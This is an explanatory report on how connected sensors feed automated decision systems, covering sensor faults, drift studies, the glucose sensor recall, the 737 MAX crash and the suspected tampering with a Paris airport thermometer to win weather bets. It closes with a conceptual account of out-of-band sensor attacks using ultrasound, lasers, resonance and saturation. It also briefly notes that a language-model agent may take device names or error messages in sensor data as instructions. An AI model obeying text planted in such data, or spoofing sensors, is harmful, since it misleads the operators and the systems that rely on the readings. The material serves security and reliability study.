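# Connected sensors as inputs to automated decision systems: security and reliability

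## What lies between a physical event and an automated decision?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices that measure or act on the world and exchange data over a network, such as thermometers, electricity meters, cameras, positioning receivers, heart monitors, valves and locks. Many of them send a continuing stream of readings, called a sensor feed, to an automated decision system, which is software that turns inputs into an action or a ruling without a person deciding each case. The software may be as complex as a car's driving program or as simple as one line that switches a heater on below 18 °C. In both cases it works only on the numbers it receives, so a wrong number can produce a wrong action even when the code works as intended.

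There is no exact count of connected devices, but estimates agree fairly well. Ericsson (2026), which makes mobile network equipment, estimates that there were 22.3 billion IoT connections at the end of 2025 and forecasts 47.1 billion by the end of 2031. Two market research firms give slightly lower figures for the end of 2025: Transforma Insights estimates 21 billion active devices, and IoT Analytics estimates 21.1 billion, 45% of them enterprise connections. These are counts of devices or connections, not sensors, and a single device may contain no sensors or dozens of them. Of Ericsson's 22.3 billion connections, some 17.5 billion are short-range, a category that Ericsson (2025) defines as largely consisting of devices that use Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and similar radio links with a typical range of up to 100 metres. Most connected devices therefore depend on other equipment nearby to pass their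 data to the wider internet.

*Networks of ‘Things’* (Voas, 2016), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides systems of this kind into five building blocks. Sensors take measurements, and software called aggregators condenses many raw readings into fewer. Communication channels carry the data, and external utilities, such as a cloud computing service, provide the infrastructure on which the rest runs. A decision trigger produces the final result. In the publication's example, two motion detectors in a living room send data over Wi-Fi to software in the cloud, and the decision trigger turns off the light when nobody is there. Because the detectors measure motion rather than presence, the light can turn off while someone is sitting still in the room.

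### One reading from a cold store

Five blocks are too coarse for finding where a reading goes wrong, so it helps to follow a single reading. In a hypothetical cold store, a food wholesaler keeps milk and meat at 3 °C, and four networked thermometers hang from the racks. One afternoon a loader props the door open, and the air around one of the thermometers warms to 6 °C.

The thermometer's transducer responds first, turning a physical quantity into an electrical signal. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, describes the transducer as two elements, one that responds to the physical stimulus and one that converts the response into a voltage or current. If the transducer produces 1 millivolt for each degree above −10 °C, it produces 16 millivolts at 6 °C. That signal is too weak and noisy to use, so an amplifier multiplies it by 100, to 1.6 volts,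 and a filter removes fluctuations faster than any real temperature change. An analog-to-digital converter then divides the range from 0 to 3.3 volts into 4,096 levels and outputs the number of the nearest one, 1985. A battery powers all of these parts, and a drop in its voltage can disturb any of them.

An older survey, by Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK* (the title is security researchers' shorthand for "systematization of knowledge"), gives this chain a simple mathematical form. Each part is a function of what comes in and of whatever noise gets mixed with it:

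*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the legitimate signal at part *i*, *n*ᵢ is the noise there, and the output *x*ᵢ₊₁ is the next part's input. In practice, the signal and noise are hard to separate once mixed. For the amplifier in the cold store, the function is 100 × (signal + noise). If 2 millivolts of stray voltage enter on the wire before the amplifier, the output is 1.8 volts and the thermometer reads 8 °C. If the same 2 millivolts enter after the amplifier, the error is 0.02 °C. Yan and colleagues represent an attack by adding a second term, chosen by the attacker, to the natural noise. They call the series of parts a "chain of blind trust" because each part typically treats its input as valid without checking it.

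Next, the device's firmware, its built-in software, converts 1985 back into a temperature using calibration constants the manufacturer stored at the factory. It attaches a device name and a time and sends the message by radio to a gateway, a small computer on the site that collects the messages of all four thermometers. The gateway may also act as an aggregator, and Voas warns that rounding and averaging lose information. For example, if three thermometers read 3 °C and one reads 6 °C, the average is 3.75 °C, and a rule with a limit of 5 °C will not respond to the open door.

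Suppose that the gateway forwards all four readings. A cloud service receives them, matches the device names to a customer's account and writes them to a database. The decision software usually reads the database rather than the thermometer itself, so it acts on the latest entry, however old. NIST (2016) points out, in a bulletin on the same five building blocks, that each block acts at particular moments, so they need to be synchronised. The software then compares 6 °C with its limit and sends a command back to the site, where a controller starts a second compressor. That controller is operational technology (OT), which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

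The table lists, for each step, what has to hold if the result is to be right, and who usually has control of it.

| Step | What has to hold | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Transducer | The air at the probe is as warm as the food; only heat moves the voltage | Component maker; whoever mounted the probe |
| Amplifier and filter | Disturbances are small beside the signal | Component maker |
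| Conversion to a number | The voltage stays within the converter's range | Component maker |
| Device software | The calibration still fits; the clock is right | Thermometer manufacturer, often through remote updates |
| Local network | Messages arrive, unchanged, from the device they name | Wholesaler or landlord |
| Gateway | Averaging and rounding keep what the decision needs | Installer or thermometer vendor |
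| Cloud service | The service is running; units and device names match | Thermometer vendor and the cloud company it rents from |
| Stored data | The latest entry is recent | Thermometer vendor |
| Rule or model | The limit suits the goods; conditions resemble those the designer had in mind | Wholesaler or a software supplier |
| Action | The command arrives and the compressor starts | Refrigeration contractor |

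The wholesaler, who owns the milk and bears the loss if it spoils, firmly controls perhaps three of these ten steps: where the probe hangs, the local network, and the limit in the rule. Voas adds that a sensor's geographic origin and manufacturer may be unknown, and that its owner may control who sees its data and when. The owner may also lease the same data to several networks at once, so a firm can believe a feed is private while a competitor reads it too.

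### What the readings feed

The last piece of software in the chain can be one of three kinds, and how a false reading causes harm depends on the kind. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as starting the second compressor if any thermometer shows more than 5 °C for ten minutes. Anyone who reads the rule can tell which readings change the outcome. An engineer can test it just below and just above the limit, and an attacker who knows the limit knows exactly how far to shift a reading.

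A learned model is a function whose internal numbers a training program has fitted to past data. In the cold store, it might forecast the temperature an hour ahead from the current readings, the weather and the delivery times, and start the cooling early. Its code does not contain the limit at which it acts, so engineers have to experiment to find out which readings would cause a wrong decision. The training data also came from thermometers. If one of them read half a degree low throughout the training year, the model now includes that error, and replacing the thermometer does not remove it.

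The third kind is a language-model agent. A language model is a learned model that takes in text and produces text, and an agent is a program that lets such a model use tools, for instance to send a message, order a repair or change a setting. The wholesaler might give an agent the latest readings, the door log, the delivery schedule and the engineers' notes, and ask it to keep the stock safe and the electricity bill low. The agent can use a note that thermometer 2 hangs next to the door, which no fixed rule could. But everything it receives is text, including device names and error messages, and the model may treat some of that text as an instruction.

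Real installations often combine these kinds in layers. For example, an agent may propose a new temperature setting, a learned model may work out when to run the compressors, and a fixed rule in the refrigeration controller may refuse any setting below −1 °C. A false reading can then mislead one layer while another still limits the harm, provided the two use different thermometers.

An open-loop control system acts without measuring the effect, like a compressor that runs for twenty minutes in every hour whatever the temperature. A closed-loop system measures the effect of each action and uses it to choose the next one. In NIST's *Control Loop* definition, sensors transmit measurements to a controller, which compares them with set points (the values it should maintain) and commands actuators such as valves and motors. The resulting changes in the process produce new sensor signals.

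Closed-loop control corrects for disturbances in the store, such as a warm delivery or an open door. It does not correct for an error in the thermometer, and it can hide one. Suppose the thermometer controlling the cooling reads 2 degrees too low. The controller holds the reading at 3.0 °C while the air stays at 5 °C, and the week's log shows an almost perfect line at the set point. If the compressor ran open-loop, the log from the same faulty thermometer would look wrong.

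### Faults and attacks, missing data and false data

A fault is an unintended failure, such as a drifting component, ice on the probe or a flat battery, while an attack is deliberate. Voas also includes faults caused by people, such as putting a sensor in the wrong place. A fault and an attack may produce the same reading. If software receives 3 °C from a store at 6 °C, it cannot determine from that number alone whether the cause is ice or a thief. Faults are easier to predict than attacks. An engineer can estimate from past records how often a thermometer drifts, and can reasonably hope that two thermometers of different makes will not drift by the same amount in the same week. An attacker chooses the moment, the size of the error and the number of thermometers affected, and may well tamper with all of them on a night when the store is full.

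Whether the data are missing or false is a separate matter, because faults and attacks can each cause either. A flat battery silences a thermometer, and so does a transmitter that drowns out its radio. Drift makes a thermometer report a false temperature, and so does a person with a heater. For the deliberate cases security researchers have fixed names. Xiao and colleagues distinguish denial of service, which makes the measurement unavailable, from spoofing, which produces a measurement that looks legitimate and is wrong. They set a property to be defended against each. Availability means that the sensor goes on serving the system in spite of disturbances from outside. Integrity means that the measurement correctly reflects the physical quantity that the sensor was designed to measure. (Their third property, confidentiality, concerns who learns a reading and has no bearing on whether the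 reading is right.)

Missing data usually do less harm than wrong data, because a gap is easy to notice and a system can have a plan for it. Badly written software hides the gap. If the database stores a missing reading as zero, the cold store appears to be at 0 °C, a believable temperature, and the compressors stop. If the display repeats the last value it received, it shows a steady 3 °C for days after the thermometer fails. Voas lists stale readings, which were valid when the sensor took them, as a separate problem. Voas also suggests having rules for readings outside the expected range, including whether control should then pass to a human or to a machine. Such a rule catches a thermometer that reports 80 °C, but it misses the false readings of 0 °C and 3 °C, and a competent attacker will also stay inside the range.

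### Why a genuine reading can be false

Authenticity means that a reading comes from the device it is attributed to and that nobody changed it on the way. A device can support this by signing its messages, which means attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that the receiver can check. Network security specialists often use "integrity" for the absence of changes on the way, but Xiao and colleagues use it for the match between the number and the physical quantity. Even a perfect signature does not establish integrity in this second sense, because the firmware can sign only the number it receives from the converter, including any error introduced at the probe, at the amplifier or in the converter. The signature then protects the erroneous number from alteration on its way to the database.

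Yan and colleagues give the simplest example, in which a person warms a thermocouple (a common type of temperature sensor) with a hairdryer. If someone did this in the cold store, the thermometer would sign and send a reading of 12 °C. The message would be authentic, but the compressors would run without pause and freeze the milk.

Yan and colleagues leave this case out of their study of sensor design because the thermometer still correctly measures the temperature near it. They also leave out the adulteration of milk with melamine, where the test correctly measures nitrogen but the buyer wants to know about protein. Whether such a reading has integrity depends on which quantity it is meant to represent. The reading of 12 °C is true of the air at the probe but false of the store and the food in it, which the wholesaler installed the thermometer to monitor. An automated decision needs a reading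 that is true of the store, since the compressors cool all of it. This is harder to achieve, because no improvement to the thermometer's circuits would help against the hairdryer. Yan and colleagues look for a remedy in the wider system, which can add other kinds of check or combine several sensors.

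## How do connected sensors fail when nobody attacks them?

Connected sensors can fail because parts age, wires work loose, batteries run down and clocks lose time. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance in smart homes, divides the resulting faults into fail-stop faults, where the sensor stops sending data, and non-fail-stop faults, where it keeps sending data but the data is wrong.

### What each fault looks like in the data

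Let *x*(*k*) be the correct value at the *k*-th reading and *y*(*k*) the value the sensor reports. The simplest fault is bias, a constant error:

*y*(*k*) = *x*(*k*) + *b*

A cold-store thermometer with *b* = −2 °C follows every rise and fall and always reads 2 degrees low. In drift, the error grows with time:

*y*(*k*) = *x*(*k*) + *d*(*k* − τ)

Here τ is the reading at which the drift begins, and *d* is a function that steadily increases or decreases. A stuck sensor reports the same value *s* regardless of the temperature, so *y*(*k*) = *s*. A spike is a brief, large error. The table adds faults in which readings are missing or mistimed.

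| Fault | What the cold store's data show | How easily an operator notices |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The right shape at the wrong level | Hard with one thermometer, easy with a good second one |
| Drift | A slope of perhaps hundredths of a degree a day | Very hard |
| Stuck value | A flat line without the usual jitter | Easy, unless the true value is steady too |
| Spike | One reading of 40 °C between two of 3 °C | Easy to see, harder to tell from a real event |
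| Missing readings | A gap | Easy, unless software fills it |
| Late readings | Correct values that arrive after the decision | Easy if each message carries the time of measurement |
| Wrong timestamp | The air warms before the door opens | Hard in one feed, easier when comparing two |

According to *Privacy-Preserving Data Quality Assessment for Time-Series IoT Sensors* (2025), a survey by Teh and colleagues found that the literature most often addresses outliers, missing data, bias, drift, noise, constant values, uncertainty and sensors stuck at zero. This list reflects how often researchers study each problem, which may not match how often it occurs in the field. Timing problems are missing from the list, but *A systematic data characteristic understanding framework towards physical-sensor big data challenges* (2025) counts duplicate timestamps and irregular intervals among the main defects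 of sensor data, and traces the irregular intervals to communication delays and lost readings. Losses can be large; *Data Quality Management in the Internet of Things*, a review, cites an experiment in which sensors delivered on average only 42% of their data.

Simple rules catch the obvious faults. In *How Accurate Are Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors?*, Mercado-Velazquez, Escamilla-Ambrosio and colleagues (2026) discarded a gas reading as stuck if it belonged to a run of ten or more identical samples. They discarded a reading as a spike if it differed from the median of the 41 samples around it by more than four times the typical deviation.

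Slow drift can pass checks on both the range of readings and the change between them. Suppose a thermometer's readings jitter by 0.2 °C and drift downward by 0.01 °C a day. After 200 days it reads 2 °C low, yet every value was plausible and no step between readings was unusual. Comparing this month's average with last month's would show a difference of 0.3 °C, which a change in the weather or the amount of stock could also produce. If the thermometer controls the cooling, the system keeps the reading near its set point, so even the downward trend disappears from the data. To find the error, someone has to compare the thermometer with a second instrument that has not drifted.

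Drift may also change a sensor's sensitivity rather than shift all its readings equally. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025) compared dissolved-oxygen sensors with an optical reference instrument over 17 days, taking 12,186 samples from each sensor. The sensors became less sensitive to changes in oxygen over time, by widely differing amounts, so a correction worked out for one would not have suited another. The reference instrument was unavailable about 40% of the time.

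### Air-quality sensors beside reference instruments

Some of the best field evidence on faults comes from cheap air-quality sensors, because researchers can mount them next to the expensive reference instruments that environmental agencies run. Barkjohn, Yaga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Long-Term Performance of Six PM2.5 Sensor Types*, did this with 58 sensors of six models at seven US sites between July 2019 and January 2021. (PM2.5 means airborne particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres.) They plotted the hourly averages month by month and inspected every plot by eye.

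Most of the faults Barkjohn and colleagues found resembled valid readings. Zeros made up 12% of one sensor model's data, often because its pump had failed. But some sensors also report zero when the air is too clean for them to measure, and deleting all such zeros would make the air look dirtier than it was. One sensor in Wisconsin jumped about 50 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) above its average for the previous week while the reference instrument showed nothing unusual. A sensor in Delaware jumped by about the same amount because of real pollution. Another sensor read 20 to 40 µg/m³ too high for hours, much like the real rise of more than 40 µg/m³ when Saharan dust reached the United States in June 2020. Barkjohn and colleagues chose not to remove spikes by formula, because a formula that worked at their sites, which were away from local sources of pollution, might delete real events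 in more polluted places.

Skipped or mistimed samples were the most common problem flagged for four of the six models. The errors also changed with the seasons. For a typical model and site, the highest and lowest monthly average errors differed by 7 µg/m³, at sites where pollution averaged only 7 to 10 µg/m³. Manufacturers have since changed or withdrawn many of these models, so the figures describe that generation of devices better than today's.

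*Validation and Correction of PM2.5 Mass Concentrations* (Khalili Hollo, Gonzalez-Beltran and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of drift. The researchers placed 50 personal monitors and five outdoor ones beside a reference instrument in Colorado in four sessions between November 2021 and February 2023. By comparing the personal monitors with one another, they found that 5% to 11% were not working. In the first session, 25 of the 55 monitors delivered too little data to use, mainly because Bluetooth connections dropped. Drift varied but stayed small through three sessions and was consistently larger in the fourth, after almost a year and a half of use. Some personal monitors' readings rose by 0.5 to 0.8 µg/m³ per day in certain periods, while others hardly changed. At 0.5 µg/m³ per day, the error reaches 10 µg/m³ in 20 days. Humidity and temperature also affect the readings and may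 explain part of the rise, but after adjusting for both, the researchers still found a statistically significant trend over time in 63% of the personal monitors.

Comparing neighbouring sensors exposes the worst ones if each drifts in its own way, but it would not have been enough in New York City, where most of the older sensors drifted in the same direction. *A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability* (Hojeily, Covert and colleagues, 2025) describes a 16-month study of sensor packages at 38 sites in the city, in which 25 packages were brought back to a reference station for checking. Packages less than 300 days old measured nitrogen dioxide with an average error close to zero, while most of the older ones read too high, by up to about 50%. The sensor also responds to ozone, and the likely cause of the error is that the built-in filter that removes ozone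 gets used up. The manufacturer's specifications put the filter's life at roughly 400 days for the ozone level in Queens. Packages installed in the same month will therefore tend to develop the same error at about the same time and continue to give similar readings.

Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues ran sensors at two London sites for ten months, and both sites had long outages. Each lost 24 consecutive days of data and had another gap of about two weeks. The causes were hardware failures, including operating-system crashes, vandalism, and worn-out sensors. The government stations used as the reference also had gaps, of about 11 and 16 days.

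### Missing and drifting inputs in a learned model

Networks like these seldom use raw readings. They convert them into concentrations with a calibration model, which is fitted while the sensor sits beside a reference instrument. This model can fail even if the sensor has not changed. Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues trained their models on data from April to October 2025 and tested them on the following November to February. They scored each month by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for anything worse. The nitrogen dioxide score fell from 0.56 in November to −0.28 in February at one site and from 0.54 to −1.06 at the other. The monthly scores for particles stayed between 0.42 and 0.78. The test months were colder than any month in the training data, which may explain the nitrogen dioxide failure, but an ageing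 sensor would also lower the score.

A missing input does its damage differently. A model fitted to three inputs needs three numbers, so when a sensor goes silent the surrounding software usually fills in a default, often that sensor's average in the training data. Suppose a model forecasts the cold store's temperature as 0.5 times the first thermometer's reading plus 0.3 times the second's and 0.2 times the third's. If the store warms to 7 °C, the forecast should be 7 °C. If the first thermometer is silent and the software fills in its usual 3 °C, the forecast is

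0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 7 = 5 °C

and a rule that acts above 5 °C does nothing. The default value is close to the truth on ordinary days and furthest from it on the days that matter.

In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) measured how far such errors spread through networks of highway traffic detectors in California. They compared two forecasting models. PatchTST predicts the traffic at each detector from that detector's own history. SOFTS condenses the histories of all detectors into one summary, which it uses in every forecast. The researchers kept half of each network working and measured errors only there. They switched off a growing share of the other half and replaced the missing readings with average values.

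With all 358 detectors of one network working, the squared error of SOFTS was 42.9% lower than that of PatchTST. With 40% of the detectors out, the advantage shrank to 8.6%, and with half of them out, SOFTS was 7.4% worse. The detectors under test were still working, but default values from the failed ones had entered the shared summary and affected every forecast. In two other networks the shared summary still helped with half the detectors out, though its advantage fell from 62.8% to 35.8% and from 39.2% to 29.1%. All these figures are averages of only two training runs, but the loss of advantage in the first network is far too large to be explained by chance differences between runs.

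The damage is largely repairable. Shabanpour and colleagues trained a version of SOFTS to estimate a silent detector's contribution to the summary from the detectors still working. In the first network, this version kept an advantage of 42.0% with half the detectors silent. But the method requires a list of the silent detectors, and a detector that drifts or sticks is left off because it keeps transmitting.

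In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, including faults that leave no gap in the data. They simulated eight faults, among them drift, noise, stuck values, missing data and distorted timing. They added each fault to the input of seven forecasting methods and left the future values to be predicted unchanged. The data came from an air-quality station, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and a freeway network. They divided the squared error with the fault by the squared error without it, so a score of 2 means that the fault doubles the squared error.

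The method that is best on clean data is often not the best on faulty data. PatchTST had the lowest error on the clean freeway data but the second-largest deterioration under its worst fault, and ModernTCN had a lower error once faults were present. This fits with the highway experiment, since a model that ignores neighbouring sensors is unaffected by their faults but still fully exposed to faults in its own sensor. No training remedy worked on every dataset. Training on inputs altered to cause the largest possible error made models less sensitive on the air-quality and wind-turbine data but more sensitive on the freeway data. The benchmark applies one simulated fault at a time, so operators would still have to test models against the faults their own sensors have shown.

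Late data may do much less harm than missing data. *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents* (2026) tested software that uses motion sensors on a person's left side, right side and trunk to recognise what the person is doing. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.696 with all three sensors, 0.492 without the left one and 0.365 without the trunk one. Delaying the data lowered the score by only 0.03. The tolerable delay depends on how quickly the situation changes, and a braking system would presumably tolerate far less than this software did.

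### Two cases in which wrong readings drove decisions

In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction of some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors. People with diabetes wear these sensors on the body, and the sensors send glucose readings to a phone or handheld reader. Internal tests had shown that some sensors could report glucose levels lower than the true ones. Abbott traced the defect to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and the company estimated that about half had already expired or been used. Worldwide, it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths "potentially associated" with the defect. Of these, 57 of the adverse events and none of the deaths were in the United States.

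The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that serious injuries had risen to 860 by 7 January 2026, with deaths still at seven, and classed the recall as the most serious type. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notice explains that a falsely low reading may lead someone to eat more carbohydrate, or to skip or delay insulin, and either will raise a glucose level that was never low. The FDA describes these sensors as intended to replace blood tests for treatment decisions, so acting on a reading was normal use. It advised users to check with a blood glucose meter whenever a reading did not match their symptoms or expectations.

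The FDA describes decisions that people made. Some wearers also connect their sensor to an insulin delivery device, and a device that adjusts doses from the reading could make the same mistake automatically. Neither Abbott nor the FDA breaks down the injuries by whether a person or a device acted on the reading. The totals also can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because the number of sensors that actually gave incorrectly low readings is unknown.

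On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight control software called MCAS acted directly on a false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down when an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gave too high a reading. Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Bellamy (2019), summarising the Indonesian investigators' final report, lists a misaligned angle-of-attack sensor among the causes, along with design flaws in MCAS, shortcomings in pilot reporting and training, and poor oversight of the aircraft's certification.

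Mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor on the left side the evening before the aircraft's last flight. According to slides on the investigation published by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF (2020), a workshop had overhauled the sensor in November 2017 and it had passed all its tests, but nobody detected that it had a bias of 21° when it was installed. The aircraft made one flight that night, with multiple faults and MCAS commands, before its last flight the next morning.

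A constant bias is easy to find with a second sensor, which the aircraft had. The flight recorder shows the two sensors disagreeing by 21° during the takeoff run. Each of the two flight control computers had access to the other's data, as the pilots' website Code7700 explains, but the design did not allow MCAS to use both sensors, so the faulty one alone determined what MCAS did. The investigators concluded that this reliance on a single sensor made MCAS vulnerable, as reported in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The pilots were supposed to be the safeguard. Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that a crew would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew, facing repeated MCAS commands that they did not understand, took longer.

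### Two-out-of-three voting and common-cause failure

Two sensors can reveal a disagreement, but they do not show which of them is wrong. With three, software can go by the majority. For numerical readings it can take the middle value, so that 3.0, 3.2 and 9.0 °C give 3.2 °C and one wild sensor has little effect. The vote fails only if at least two of the three are wrong. (Strictly, two faulty sensors might err in opposite directions and leave a correct value in the middle, so this count is a little pessimistic.)

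Suppose that each sensor fails with probability *p* = 0.01 over some period, independently of the others. There are three ways to choose the two that fail, and one way for all three to fail, so the probability that the vote fails is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003

This is about 34 times better than a single sensor. Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures are common-cause failures, in which one cause makes all three sensors fail at once. Such a failure occurs with probability 0.001 and always defeats the vote. Each sensor also fails independently with probability 0.009, and these failures defeat the vote with a probability of about 0.00024. The total probability that the vote fails is then about 0.0012, which is four times worse than before and only eight times better than a single sensor.

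About four-fifths of that risk now comes from the shared cause, and adding sensors does not reduce that part. With five sensors and a majority of three, the risk from independent failures almost vanishes, but the total stays just above 0.001. Better sensors also help less than they would if all failures were independent. If *p* falls to 0.001 and a tenth of failures are still shared, the vote fails about 34 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. The one-tenth share is assumed for the arithmetic, and an operator who wants a real figure has to look for the causes its own sensors share.

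Some of those causes appear in the cases above. Three glucose sensors from Abbott's faulty production line could all have read low, and the vote would have accepted the error. The ozone filters in New York wear out on a similar schedule across a whole network. The PurpleAir monitors in the study by Barkjohn and colleagues each contain two identical particle sensors. Comparing the two exposes most false spikes, because both are very unlikely to produce one in the same hour. But damp air made the monitors read too high at most sites, and comparing the sensors does not reveal this error because both sample the same air. Using sensors of different makes, factories and ages removes some shared causes, but not a shared power supply or room. An attacker can also make several sensors fail together.

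Voting also depends on the sensors measuring the same thing. When the loader propped open the cold store's door, one thermometer read 6 °C and the other three read 3 °C. A majority vote would have discarded the only reading that revealed the open door.

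## Can an attacker make a working sensor report something false?

An attacker can often make a working sensor report a false value without touching its electronics or its network. The simplest way is to change the quantity being measured at the sensor, as in the earlier example of a hairdryer pointed at a thermometer. Other examples are covering a light sensor with a sheet of paper and holding an ice pack against a cold-store probe.

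### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

In April 2026, someone appears to have caused a false reading from a working sensor at the weather station run by Météo-France, the national weather service, at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket, an online betting platform, was taking bets on Paris's daily high temperature and settling them using only that station's figure.

The first odd reading came at about 18:30 on 6 April, when the temperature rose by 4 °C in 12 minutes and dropped again five minutes later, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). The second came on 15 April. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* gives the station's own figures, which show 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, a gradual fall, and then a jump from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Each spike set the highest temperature of its day.

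The two days' contracts attracted about US$1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than twice the usual amount for Paris temperatures that month. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 on 15 April that the temperature would go above 18 °C and made a profit of $21,398. That return of about 181 times the stake implies a market probability of roughly 0.55%. *French police probe alleged tampering with weather sensor to win bets* (Down, 2026) reports that three accounts made more than $280,000 by betting on 19 °C that day. Sources differ on one user's winnings for 6 April, with Clubic reporting $16,500 and *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reporting $14,000.

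The attack was easy because the contracts were settled on the daily maximum, which depends only on the highest reading, so a few warm minutes were enough. If the contracts had used the 24-hour average, an extra 5 °C for a quarter of an hour would have raised the result by only about 0.05 °C. The attacker would have had to stand beside the station for most of the day to have a similar effect.

There is good evidence that the air over the airport did not warm up. The French analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the 15 April spike. Humidity at the airport station also fell abruptly at about the same time, as it would near a source of dry heat. Warming air from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C without adding moisture cuts its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%, because warmer air can hold more water vapour. A fault in the thermometer's electronics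 alone would probably not have changed the humidity reading.

Météo-France inspected the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told the *Financial Times*, whose report Down quotes, that its reasons were "physical findings on one of our instruments" and its analysis of the data. It has not published those findings. The hairdryer mentioned in nearly every account of the case comes from guesses and jokes on betting and weather forums, where other people suggested a lighter, a laser or boiling water. The station was easy to reach, since it stood beside a public road behind a barrier one metre high, and no camera covered it. A padlock appeared on the instrument shelter only after the suspicions became public.

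Later reports add little about what happened. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, says that the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit began investigating on 4 May and that weather sensors "may have been hacked". None of the press accounts describes a break-in to a computer. The regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on 16 July, chiefly because the site promoted unlicensed gambling. Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique*, which reported in August that Polymarket was contesting the block, still called the manipulation presumed. Nobody has publicly identified the owner of the winning account, who deleted it, or shown that this person interfered with the instrument.

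Polymarket switched to a station at Paris-Le Bourget airport on 19 April. It did not cancel the contracts or refund the losing bets. The market analyst Aakash Gupta, quoted by Clubic, objected that this replaced one exposed instrument with another. This seems right, because the new contracts still depend on one outdoor thermometer whose location anyone can look up, and the reward for warming it is the same.

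Other decisions also rely on the airport's readings. Ruben Hallali, who heads a Paris weather-data firm, reported the anomaly to Météo-France. He noticed it because his company certifies insurance that pays out whenever a measured condition occurs, without proof of loss. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway. Whoever warmed the thermometer to win a bet would also have fed a false temperature into all of these decisions.

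### Signals that a sensor was not designed to measure

An out-of-band attack deceives a sensor with a signal that it was not designed to measure, such as sound aimed at a motion sensor. Heating a thermometer would not count, because a thermometer is designed to respond to heat. In their general account of these attacks, Xiao and colleagues describe each part of a sensor by its intended response, *y* = *f*(*x*), and then ask what besides *x* can change *y*.

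An out-of-range signal is of the right physical kind but too strong, or at a frequency outside the intended range. The designers of a microphone want it to pick up sound between 20 Hz and 20 kHz, but its diaphragm also moves a little in response to ultrasound, which people cannot hear. A cross-field signal is of a different physical kind altogether. In the simplest case it adds an unwanted term to the output:

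*y* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*z*)

Here *x* is the quantity the sensor should measure, *z* is the foreign signal, and *g* describes how the part responds to it. A laser beam whose brightness varies in the pattern of a spoken sentence can make a microphone record that sentence in a silent room. The light warms parts of the microphone, which makes the diaphragm move, and the microphone converts this movement into a voltage. Xiao and colleagues sort physical signals into seven kinds (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) and arrange the possible conversions between them in a seven-by-seven grid. A sensor is vulnerable if some chain of these conversions can turn a signal the attacker can produce into an electrical one inside the sensor.

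Wires are one such path, because any conductor can act as an antenna. A wire picks up a radio wave best when it is about a quarter of the wavelength long. In the cold store, 2 millivolts of stray voltage on the wire before the amplifier raised the reading by 2 °C. A radio transmitter could also produce a stray voltage, but it would swing between positive and negative hundreds of millions of times a second and average zero. It can shift a temperature reading steadily only if something in the circuit converts it into a constant voltage. Sound and ultrasound present a similar problem for an attacker, since they usually vibrate much faster than the quantities the sensor measures change. Four effects can help an attacker overcome this problem.

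A mass on a spring has a natural frequency, and small pushes at that frequency build up into a large movement, as they do on a playground swing. This effect is called **resonance**. Many motion sensors contain a microscopic mass on springs, so a quiet sound at the mass's natural frequency can move it further than a loud sound at a different frequency.

**Nonlinearity** creates frequencies that were not in the original signal. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a constant. A real one behaves more like

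*f*′(*x*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + …

and the squared term mixes signals together. If two ultrasonic tones at 30 and 31 kHz enter, squaring their sum produces several new tones, including one at the difference, 1 kHz. The filter after the amplifier removes everything above the range of hearing but lets the 1 kHz tone through, because it looks like ordinary sound. This is how inaudible ultrasound can become an audible command inside a voice assistant. The same squared term, applied to a single radio wave, leaves a constant voltage behind, because the square of a positive or negative number is positive.

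**Saturation** occurs when a signal exceeds what a part can handle. A bright enough light drives an optical sensor to its maximum output, which blinds it. Saturation may be more useful to an attacker when the signal alternates between positive and negative. Suppose an amplifier can output only voltages between −1 and +2, and a false signal would drive it alternately to +3 and −3. It outputs +2 and −1 instead, which raises the average from zero to +0.5 volts. A filter that smooths out the rapid changes then passes on a steady 0.5 volts.

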